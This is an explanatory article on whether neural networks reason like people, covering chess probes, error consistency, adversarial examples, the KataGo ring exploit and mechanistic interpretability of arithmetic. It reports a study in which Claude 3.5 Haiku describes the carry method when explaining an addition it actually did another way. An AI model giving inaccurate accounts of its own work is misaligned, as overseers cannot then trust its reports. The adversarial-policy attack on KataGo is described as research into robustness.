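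A person would normally check the opponent's reply, but transplanting activity on the reply's square had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter. They also chose puzzles that demand look-ahead, so the results don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary positions. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

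### Do the later layers become alien?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues argued that the gap between human and machine thinking is much wider. They used an 18-layer transformer with 270 million weights from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). The network had learned from Stockfish's evaluations, without self-play.

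Lomasov and colleagues trained probes for six chess concepts, such as knight outposts (knights supported by pawns deep in enemy territory) and control of the centre. The examples came from 1,500 positions that experts had labelled by theme. In layers 2 and 5, the best probes identified concepts with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, and guessing would achieve about 50%. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations and that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking.

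They also tested the probes on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. Experts picked 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on these positions. For knight outposts, for example, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. Lomasov and colleagues describe the overall drop as 10–20% and take it as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. The losses in their table are smaller, ranging from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averaging about 7.6.

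A drop of that size could come from the probe rather than the network. If knight outposts in ordinary games tend to occur with certain pawn formations, a probe may learn to detect those formations instead, and it will then fail on shuffled positions even if the network recognises outposts. Retraining the probes on Chess960 alone didn't generally help, but they then had only 40 examples of each concept from which to learn weights for 1,024 numbers at each place they were applied.

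Evidence also suggests that such networks learn more than memorised positions. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a separate network of about the same size on data that excluded certain positions, such as those with three white queens. The network still chose legal moves on 97.2% of boards with extra pieces and on 96.5% of Chess960 starting positions. Its strategy transferred less well, as it picked Stockfish's top move 22.7% of the time in Chess960 starting positions, compared with 56.3% in ordinary test positions. However, starting positions often allow several good moves, and its choice was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time, compared with 94.2% in ordinary positions.

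The decline across layers has at least two explanations that don't involve non-human thinking. First, the network may still encode the concept in a form the probe can't detect. Suppose a network marks an outpost by activating exactly one of two units, and otherwise activates both or neither. The two units contain all the information needed to identify an outpost, but no weighted sum of them can separate the two cases. Second, the concept may have moved to a different place in the sequence. Two of the three kinds of probe examined only the last place, where the network produces its answer. The third examined every place, but it scored only 57–67% on ordinary chess in the main comparison, so its failure in the late layers is weak evidence that the concept is gone.

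The network may instead drop the information because it no longer needs it. Lomasov and colleagues fed in each position together with the network's chosen move, so the late layers only had to score that move. A person who has settled on a move can also stop thinking about the centre. Cruz found a similar pattern in Leela, where future moves became much harder to read at the last layer, probably because the output stage makes little use of them.

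The high scores in the early layers, up to 85%, may partly reflect the input rather than what the network learned. These layers are close to the raw board, where an advanced pawn or an open file is easy to see, and Lomasov and colleagues report no control with an untrained network. If so, the later decline would partly be a loss of raw detail. Their results do show that simple probes fail in the later layers, but an alien representation is only one of several possible reasons.

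### Readable but unused

Probes can also mislead by finding concepts that the network doesn't use. Stockfish has a score for "imbalance", which concerns the mix of pieces on each side. McGrath and colleagues could read this score from AlphaZero's early layers but not from its last shared layer, and it had almost no weight in predicting the network's forecasts.

Researchers usually intervene on a network to test whether a computation affects its output, but even interventions don't guarantee that the computation decides the outcome. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues. They passed the activity at each layer directly to the output stage to see which move the network would have played if it had stopped there. In 8,648 hard puzzles, the move from a middle layer was right but the final move was wrong,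 including some puzzles where the right move was an immediate checkmate.

The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Probes read the later move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved, and interventions on that move still changed the probability of the right answer. But the last layers favoured safer play. Of the lost solutions, 87% involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activity at layer 13 to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

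These results also count against assuming by default that late layers work in ways foreign to humans. Leela's playing strength rose most sharply in its last few layers, and a familiar idea, caution, describes much of what changed there. Human players also make the mistake of choosing a safe move over a winning sacrifice. However, Sandmann and colleagues warn that they measured caution with Stockfish's formulas, which may only approximate what the network represents.

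### Concepts without a name

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only look for concepts that somebody has already defined. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, which describes an attempt to extract new chess concepts, calls studying machines through human knowledge a bias that limits what people can discover. Researchers also tend to study the parts of a network that are easiest to interpret. For example, the analysis in *Chessformer* (2026) covers only the fourth and fifth layers of a chess network, partly to save computation and partly because a first look suggested that these layers held the most interpretable representations.

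One alternative is to split a network's activity into recurring patterns first and work out what they mean afterwards. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They trained simpler stand-ins for its layers, in which only a few out of thousands of patterns are active at once. They then wrote a rule in chess terms for some of the patterns and checked how well it fitted. One pattern marked squares that the player's own knight could reach. It was active on 61% of the squares that fitted this rule and never on squares that didn't.

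The fit was much looser for a pattern that Lin and colleagues labelled as the opposing queen's threat of checkmate. Only 67% of its activity matched the rule, and it was active in just 10% of the cases where the rule applied. They think the second figure is low because their rules are coarser than the patterns. If so, this pattern responds to a narrower class of threats than the label describes. That class could be a useful category that no player has named, or just an arbitrary part of a familiar one. The list can't be used to estimate how common such cases are, because they chose its entries for being interpretable.

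McGrath and colleagues tried a simpler decomposition on AlphaZero. They could interpret some of the resulting patterns, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained.

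## Tests that compare the errors of machines and people

Researchers can learn about a network's method from where it fails, even though many of the patterns inside it have no name. Suppose Ann plays number scrabble by adding, while Carla plays it by looking for lines on a magic square. Both play in a hurry and overlook one win in five. Ann will tend to miss the sums she finds awkward, while Carla will tend to miss the diagonals. Their scores are equal, but someone with a list of the positions each got wrong could guess which of them was adding.

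### Measuring whether errors coincide

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned this idea into a measure called error consistency. Two observers, who may be people or programs, answer the same questions, and each answer counts only as right or wrong. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of questions that both got right or both got wrong. Some agreement will happen by chance. If the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

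c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, κ, is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose a person and a program each label 100 photographs and each get 80 right. By chance, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). The value of κ then depends on how many photographs both get wrong.

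| Photographs both got wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 14 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that κ can be read as a rate of copying when the two accuracies are equal. A κ of 0.63 is what one would expect if the program copied the person's result, right or wrong, on 63% of the photographs and made unrelated errors on the rest.

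Unequal accuracies distort the measure. Suppose the program gets 95 photographs right and the person still gets 80. Even if all five of the program's errors fall among the person's 20, κ is only 0.35. If a program makes no errors, κ is zero against any person who makes some. The measure therefore becomes less useful as a program approaches mastery, which is when its method becomes most interesting. Klein and colleagues recommend using material so hard that people get half of it right, because κ then keeps its copying interpretation whatever the program's accuracy.

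Geirhos and colleagues regard similar errors as necessary, but not sufficient, for a shared strategy. However, two people who both add, and who slip at random when tired, would have a κ near zero despite using the same method. The κ between a machine and a person therefore means little without the κ between two people on the same questions.

### Texture, shape and invisible features

The best-known difference in errors comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), for which Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When the answer was one of the two objects, people went by shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising photographs, did so 22% of the time. In ordinary photographs, cats have both the shape and the fur of cats,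 so either cue leads to the right answer and you can't tell from accuracy which one was used.

The 2020 study measured error consistency on these pictures. The average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person. It was 0.066 between a person and CORnet-S, a network that its developers had modelled on the primate visual system. The errors of CORnet-S closely matched those of ResNet-50, with a κ of 0.711. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and the 16 networks they tested very likely use different strategies.

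That conclusion is probably right about the texture pictures, but κ supports it less than it seems to. Shape counts as the correct answer there, so a network that relies on texture will be wrong much more often than a person. If people got 80% right and a network 20%, κ couldn't exceed 0.12. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low scores at least partly to such gaps in accuracy. Its own comparison, using recordings from monkeys' brains, found a κ of 0.13 between networks and monkeys and 0.22 between monkeys, a much smaller difference. The 2020 study's results were also less stark for silhouettes. People recognised 75% of them and networks 54% on average, and the networks that were better at ordinary photographs made errors more like people's.

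Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied pictures altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a network changes its answer. These are called adversarial examples. The researchers altered photographs until a network gave each one a chosen wrong label, and then assigned the photographs those labels. A dog might be labelled "cat", so the whole collection looked mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network only on this collection. In one version of the experiment, the new network correctly labelled 44% of unaltered photographs, where guessing among the ten categories would score 10%.

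The new network can only have learned this from the tiny alterations, so they must contain patterns that people don't notice but that help to distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs. This is better evidence of a non-human representation than the errors alone, because it shows that some of the network's right answers come from the same source as its wrong ones.

A third method generates images or sounds that a network treats as nearly the same as natural ones. Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's activity at one layer for a natural image or sound, then adjusted noise until it produced nearly the same activity. If the network ignored the same details as people do, the result should still look or sound like the original to a person. When the researchers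 matched late layers, people usually couldn't recognise the result.

Other networks often couldn't recognise it either, which seems to conflict with the 2020 finding that networks make very similar errors. The two results are compatible if networks misclassify the same photographs but differ in what they ignore in images very unlike photographs. So a high κ on one set of pictures doesn't show that two systems share a representation.

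### Newer vision models

Klein and colleagues re-analysed results, first published in 2021, for 52 networks and several people on distorted photographs. They repeatedly resampled the data to estimate how much each score might vary by chance. People still agreed with each other more than any network agreed with them, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The re-analysis doesn't remove the effect of unequal accuracies, which also favours pairs of people. The network closest to people was a transformer trained on pictures with captions, but many of the differences between networks were too small to trust. Even with 400 trials, the uncertainty in a single κ spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the human–machine gap, and Klein and colleagues advise using at least 1,000 trials.

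Today's general-purpose models also accept pictures, and they make fewer errors than the systems in those studies. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) follows a decade of models that describe scenes in words. Failures to recognise objects became rarer over the years, and models built on large language models seldom left out relevant things that they had recognised. They still made some odd mistakes, such as when a Gemini model mistook a lamp for a second gun. We can't infer from a fall in errors whether the remaining ones match people's. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a variant of κ to compare language models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes. Because this measures the models' similarity to each other, they could be converging on mistakes that people don't make.

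### The ring that KataGo can't see

An opponent can probe for errors much more thoroughly than a fixed set of questions can. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat it. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo, used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and learned only from its own turns. It first found a trick that exploited the rules for ending a game. After the researchers blocked the trick and trained again, the adversary found a more interesting way to win.

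In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Players call a group alive if the opponent can't capture it and dead if nothing can save it. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't try to save the ring until it was too late.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo ran 4,096 search simulations per move, which makes it much stronger than any human player. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it ran ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour for each move even on a good home computer. Yet the adversary plays Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs.

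A Go expert among the researchers learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. As far as the researchers know, people had used and studied KataGo for years without exploiting this weakness, but the attack was easy to learn once a machine had found it.

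KataGo badly misjudges these positions. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often reverses this only one move before the capture. A beginner would judge the ring correctly by counting the empty points it still touches, a rule that works for a group of any shape. KataGo evidently uses a less general method. Its developer, David Wu, suggested that the network had learned to judge whether a group is alive through a local calculation that fails on larger groups.

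KataGo's lost games can't show what that calculation is, so Wang and colleagues compared its internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, with the ring closed in one and open in the other. The difference in activity was concentrated in a few parts of layer 26, and training against the attack changed the same parts. This suggests where the fault is, but it doesn't yet explain how the calculation works.

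Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences and trained new adversaries against each of them.

| Defence | Games the new adversary won | KataGo-style program's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Starting some self-play games from ring positions | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% | 65,536 |
| Replacing the network with a transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

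Each retrained program coped well with the attacks it had seen, and the first two defences made new attacks harder to find. But new adversaries could still beat the programs by changing only the size and position of the ring, or the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues note that people find the variants about equally easy to defend against. Learning to handle one ring did little to prepare the programs for the next. The networks apparently lack the single concept that a person has for all of these shapes.

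The third defence also tested Wu's suggestion that the problem might come from KataGo's convolutional design, which combines information from neighbouring points first. A transformer can combine information from anywhere on the board, but it had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that attacks a ring. They also found a different attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. The attack beat a KataGo network from December 2023 in 91% of games at 512 simulations per move.

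### Right answers from the wrong rule

A machine can also give the right answer for a reason that would fail elsewhere. Claas Beger and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* They used puzzles in the style of ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzle-writers built each puzzle around a simple idea, such as inside and outside.

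Models often receive the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. If the intended rule is to keep the largest object, and that object happens to have the highest digit in every example, then keeping the object with the highest digit also fits the examples and may give the same answer on the test grid. The researchers therefore asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. Some models matched people's accuracy on the text version, but the best models' rules captured the intended idea far less often than people's did, and often relied on surface features.

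When the models received the grids as images, their accuracy fell sharply, but a substantial share of the rules they wrote down still captured the intended idea. They often failed to apply those rules correctly. Accuracy therefore understated their grasp of the ideas when the grids were images and overstated it in the other format. The method's weakness is that a model may not have used the rule it wrote down.

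Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving a network a new task. They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' movements well. Newton's law of gravitation explains these movements with one formula, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers then trained the network further on examples of the forces. This should have been enough for a network that already relied on Newton's law to predict the forces well, but the transformer predicted them badly. The formula the researchers fitted to its predictions was not Newton's, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

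This is good evidence that the network predicted orbits without a single general law, but weaker evidence that its method was non-human. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, and astronomers before Kepler made useful predictions from an Earth-centred model. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with a law that took people a very long time to find, not with what a person would learn from the same data.

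### Giving people and machines the same hidden rule

A fairer comparison would start people and machines on the same unfamiliar task. But machines usually need far more practice, so comparing learning speed mostly measures that difference. *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?* (Bier, Kantor and colleagues, 2019) proposes comparing which rules are harder for each learner instead. If people learn rule A more easily than rule B and machines learn B more easily than A, the difference can't come from one learner simply being slower.

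Pulick, Menkov and colleagues (2023) carried out such a test in *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules*. The player sees a board of six squares by six with eight or nine pieces on it, and has to move each piece into one of four buckets at the corners. A hidden rule decides which moves the game accepts. About 25 people tried each rule. Two reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN and REINFORCE, also learned each rule 50 times, starting from random weights. The four basic rules all gave a random move a one in four chance of success:

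- Each piece goes into the bucket nearest its quarter of the board.
- Pieces go alternately into the bottom-left and top-right buckets.
- Pieces go into the four buckets in clockwise order.
- Each shape has its own bucket.

For both algorithms, the rules increased in difficulty in the order listed, and the shape rule was by far the hardest. People found all the rules about equally hard. The only significant difference for people was that the quarters rule was easier than the alternating one, as it was for the algorithms. With so few people per rule, the experiment could have missed moderate differences, so this part of it doesn't establish a reversal.

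In the second part, the researchers loosened each rule so that the game accepted more moves. In one version of the clockwise rule, for example, every second piece could go anywhere. Loosening a rule always made it easier for the algorithms. For people, it made no clear difference to the quarters and shape rules but made the alternating and clockwise rules harder, even though lucky guesses became more common.

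Pulick and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Someone who suspects that the rule is "clockwise" learns a lot when the game rejects a move, because the rejection eliminates other possibilities. A free move succeeds whatever the player believes, so it seems to confirm wrong ideas as well as right ones. The algorithms adjust their preferences towards moves that succeed instead of testing ideas in this way, and a looser rule gives them more ways to succeed. If this is right, the difference comes from how people and the algorithms learn, and more practice wouldn't remove it. But the study didn't test the explanation directly, and it provides little evidence about other kinds of machine learner.

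The algorithms had trouble with shapes because the researchers encoded the board so that a star on one square had nothing in common with a star on another. The algorithms had to learn that the two were alike, which people see at once. In *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since developed an encoding that lists each piece as one object with a colour, a shape and a position, to compare how a transformer learns from each format.

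People also bring knowledge to the game. Bier and colleagues describe puzzles in which people had to say what distinguished one set of drawings from another. More than 95% succeeded when the answer was triangles versus circles, 76% when it was threes versus fours, and only 36% when it was a narrowing in the middle, for which there is no everyday word. An algorithm that starts from random weights has no such vocabulary, so part of any difference between its order of difficulty and people's may come from what people learned before the experiment.

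### Human shortcuts and missing experience

People take shortcuts too. Bier and colleagues report that a large minority of people who can correctly define an even number still classify numbers such as 798 as odd. They suggest that people judge partly by resemblance to typical even numbers, and 798 seems less typical than 400. The "invisible" features in photographs may also affect people slightly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran et al., 2023) found that tiny alterations designed to mislead networks also nudged people's choices in the same direction.

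So a test has to compare the machine's errors with the errors people actually make, not just show that the machine departs from the ideal rule. The KataGo result is strong by that standard, because amateurs handle the rings easily. Beger and colleagues' result is reasonably strong, because they also collected rules from people.

Another possible reply is that a machine fails because it never had the relevant experience. Researchers can test this by giving it that experience. In 2019, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on pictures whose surface textures they had replaced at random. The same network design then classified by shape 81% of the time, up from 22%. A difference in training pictures is therefore enough to explain most of the texture bias.

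More experience didn't fix this weakness in the Go programs. During the nine rounds of retraining, 18% of KataGo's games were against an adversary that used the ring attack, but it still lost to new versions of the attack. A person who has understood one example can usually handle the others, so KataGo probably represents living and dead groups differently from people, at least where rings are concerned. However, rings are rare in normal games, and the losses are not evidence of how KataGo judges ordinary groups, which it handles better than any professional.

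## Arithmetic methods recovered from trained networks

Wang and colleagues identified roughly where in KataGo the trouble with rings arises, but not what the faulty calculation is. Researchers have written out a network's method for one small arithmetic task and checked it against the network's internal activity.

The task is addition modulo 113. You add two whole numbers between 0 and 112, and if the total reaches 113, you subtract 113. For example, 50 + 70 makes 120, which becomes 7. People do the same with 12 when they add hours on a clock, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

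Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 8 follows 7 or that 50 ends in a zero, so it had no digits to add in columns. It soon answered every training sum correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

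### Numbers as angles

On a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks, numbered from 0, you can add 70 to 50 by starting at 50 and turning 70 marks further. You pass 0 on the way and stop at 7. You don't have to subtract 113, because a full turn brings the dial back to where it was.

A network can't turn a dial, but it can multiply and add. If w is the angle between neighbouring marks, the number a sits at the angle wa, and the network stores that position as two numbers, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Two identities from school trigonometry then give the position of the sum:

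cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network next gives every possible answer c a score, which measures how close c is to that position:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its highest value, 1, when its angle is a whole number of turns. The angle w(a + b − c) is a whole number of turns only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113. Only one c from 0 to 112 meets that condition, and it is the right answer. The network picks the c with the highest score.

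For 50 + 70, with w = 360°/113, or about 3.19°, the positions are as follows.

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 159.3° | −0.935 | 0.354 |
| 70 | 223.0° | −0.731 | −0.682 |
| 7 | 22.3° | 0.925 | 0.379 |

The first identity gives (−0.935)(−0.731) − (0.354)(−0.682) = 0.684 + 0.241 = 0.925. The second gives (0.354)(−0.731) + (−0.935)(−0.682) = −0.259 + 0.638 = 0.379. These are the cosine and sine for 7, so 7 gets a score of 1.

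The wrong answers 6 and 8 both score 0.998, only 0.002 below the correct answer, 7. Exact arithmetic would still pick 7, but a network's arithmetic is approximate, and its errors could easily exceed that margin. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that one dial gives high scores to the right answer's neighbours.

The network avoids this problem by using several dials at once. On a dial with frequency k, each number sits k marks beyond the one before it, so w becomes k × 360°/113. With k = 14, the scores of 6 and 8 fall to 0.71. But 15 now scores 0.998, because it is eight steps from 7 and eight steps of 14 marks come to 112, one mark short of a full turn. Every dial gives some wrong answers high scores, but these answers differ from dial to dial, so the right answer has the highest total when the scores are added. The network that Nanda and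 colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If those five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

### Checking each step

As number scrabble showed, different procedures can produce identical answers. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) therefore require more of an explanation than matching the network's answers. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's internal activity.

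The account of modular addition does well by that standard. Nanda and colleagues found that the network's last step uses only ten combinations of its hidden units (the units between input and output), one for the cosine and one for the sine at each frequency. One of these combinations was 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb). The identity for cos(w(a+b)) requires the two multipliers to be equal, and they nearly are.

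They also altered the network and measured the effect on its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else cut it by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 hidden units with trigonometric formulas raised it by only 3%. When they removed the ten combinations from the hidden activity, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

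Knowing the method also let the researchers see when the network learned it. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it built up the dial method, but its accuracy on new sums barely improved because the memorised answers still interfered. Training also penalised large weights, and this penalty then removed the memorised answers, causing the sudden jump in accuracy. Someone watching only the test scores would have thought the network learned the method thousands of passes later than it did. Accounts of the order in which AlphaGo Zero learned Go could contain the same kind of error, because they are based on its games.

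### The pizza method

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that the dial method is only one of the ways neural networks do modular addition. The researchers trained two very similar transformers on addition modulo 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer, and it used the dial method, which they call the clock. In the other, they fixed the attention heads to give the inputs equal weight. Both networks learned to answer perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but the one with fixed attention combined them differently.

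The pizza method places the two numbers on a circle and takes the point halfway between them, which lies inside the circle. On a clock face, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both make 4, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 2. 10 + 6 also makes 4, but its midpoint lies on the other side of the centre, towards 8. Every pair that makes 4 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, and every other total has its own line. The network then finds the line nearest to the midpoint. The method gets its name from the areas around the lines, which look like slices of pizza.

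The pizza method is weakest when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different totals, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines cross. Each score in the pizza method is the clock method's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which approaches zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides. Confidence should therefore depend on the difference between the numbers if a network uses the pizza method, but not if it uses the clock method.

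Zhong and colleagues tested this by leaving each network with only one of its circles. The first network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers being added, while the second's did not depend on the difference. Overall, the first network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because two numbers that lie opposite each other on one circle usually don't on another.

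The strength of the attention largely determined which method a network learned. When the researchers blended fixed and normal attention in varying proportions, networks switched sharply from the pizza method to the clock method as the share of normal attention rose. Wider networks switched at a higher share. A design choice unrelated to arithmetic can therefore determine which procedure a network learns.

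*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that in two-layer networks, the random starting weights determine which frequencies each unit learns. Training doesn't always produce one frequency per unit; Memana (2026) gives a single-unit counterexample in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*.

Telling the methods apart also takes care. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial outputs that followed the pizza method and found that the clock formula explained 81% of their variation. The reverse comparison gave the same figure. A good fit to one formula is therefore weak evidence until someone has tried the other. A better test is whether the network's confidence depends on the difference between the input numbers. By that test, all the networks in the paper used the clock method.

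In the sample studied in *The Clock and the Pizza*, the two methods that people understand were confined to the minority of networks with circular representations. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly had such representations, and among networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left those methods for later work. The cut-off for circularity was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have been nearly circular. The percentages also come from networks whose design the researchers had deliberately varied.

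The clock's trigonometry also appears outside this family of experiments. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator to take pictures representing a and b and draw the picture for their sum, and found the same products of sines and cosines inside the model.

### 36 + 59 in a language model

General-purpose language models learn arithmetic from text, along with everything else they learn. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59.

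Single units in such a model often take part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. They trained a stand-in for parts of the model, much like the ones Lin and colleagues later used on Leela. The stand-in had 30 million patterns, or "features". The researchers then traced which features activated which others on the way to an answer, and tested the result by changing activity in the original model.

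The network added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. The first estimated the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The second used only the last digits, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

The last-digit path contains a memorised table of one-digit sums, like the one every schoolchild has. The model uses the entry for 6 + 9 in surprising places, such as an academic citation, where it helped to predict the year of publication. The journal's volume number was 36, and the year before the journal began was 1959, so the volume appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that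 the feature does what its label suggests, because the last digit changed to exactly what the table entry requires.

The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the trace for that conversation contained the same features as before, so the model had described the method people teach, which it had learned from text, instead of the one it used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations, but learned to do them because training rewarded correct answers.

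The reply was partly right, since 6 + 9 does supply the final 5. It is also only one example, from a model that answered immediately without writing out any steps. The mismatch does mean that asking a model how it adds is a poor way to find out, but it doesn't by itself make the model's method non-human, because people can also be wrong about how they reached an answer.

### A spiral or a bag of rules

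Two other studies of open models seem to disagree. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that language models use a version of the clock method. They studied three models with six to eight billion weights (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B) on sums of two numbers below 100. Each model represented a number by combining its position on a straight line, ordered by size, with its positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix.

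Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the spiral by giving it a sum and replacing its activity for the first number with the spiral's version of a different number. They then measured how much the score rose for the answer that would be correct with the new number. It rose by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the model's real activity for that number and 6.1 when they inserted a general statistical summary of that activity. GPT-J appears to carry the spirals for both numbers to the end of the sum, build the spiral for the total in its middle layers and read the answer from it in the later layers. They could not isolate how the model builds the total, and they note that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated this step in their much smaller network either.

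In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models, and concluded that the models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, about 200 units in each of the later layers were enough for correct arithmetic. Each unit seemed to follow a crude rule. For 226 − 68, one unit that responds to results between 150 and 180 slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other rules depend on whether a number is even, or on its remainder when divided by some number. No single rule gives the answer, but many of them raise the score of 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

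Researchers matched 91% of the most important units to at least one type of rule. When they switched off all the units for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. Switching off 25 relevant units per layer in Pythia-6.9B brought accuracy close to zero, even in versions from early in its training.

The 91% overstates how fully the rules describe the units, because a unit counted as following a rule if its activity overlapped with the rule's predictions by 60%. The rules also do little to explain the model's mistakes. On average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, and the rules' combined support for the right answer was only slightly lower on the problems it got wrong.

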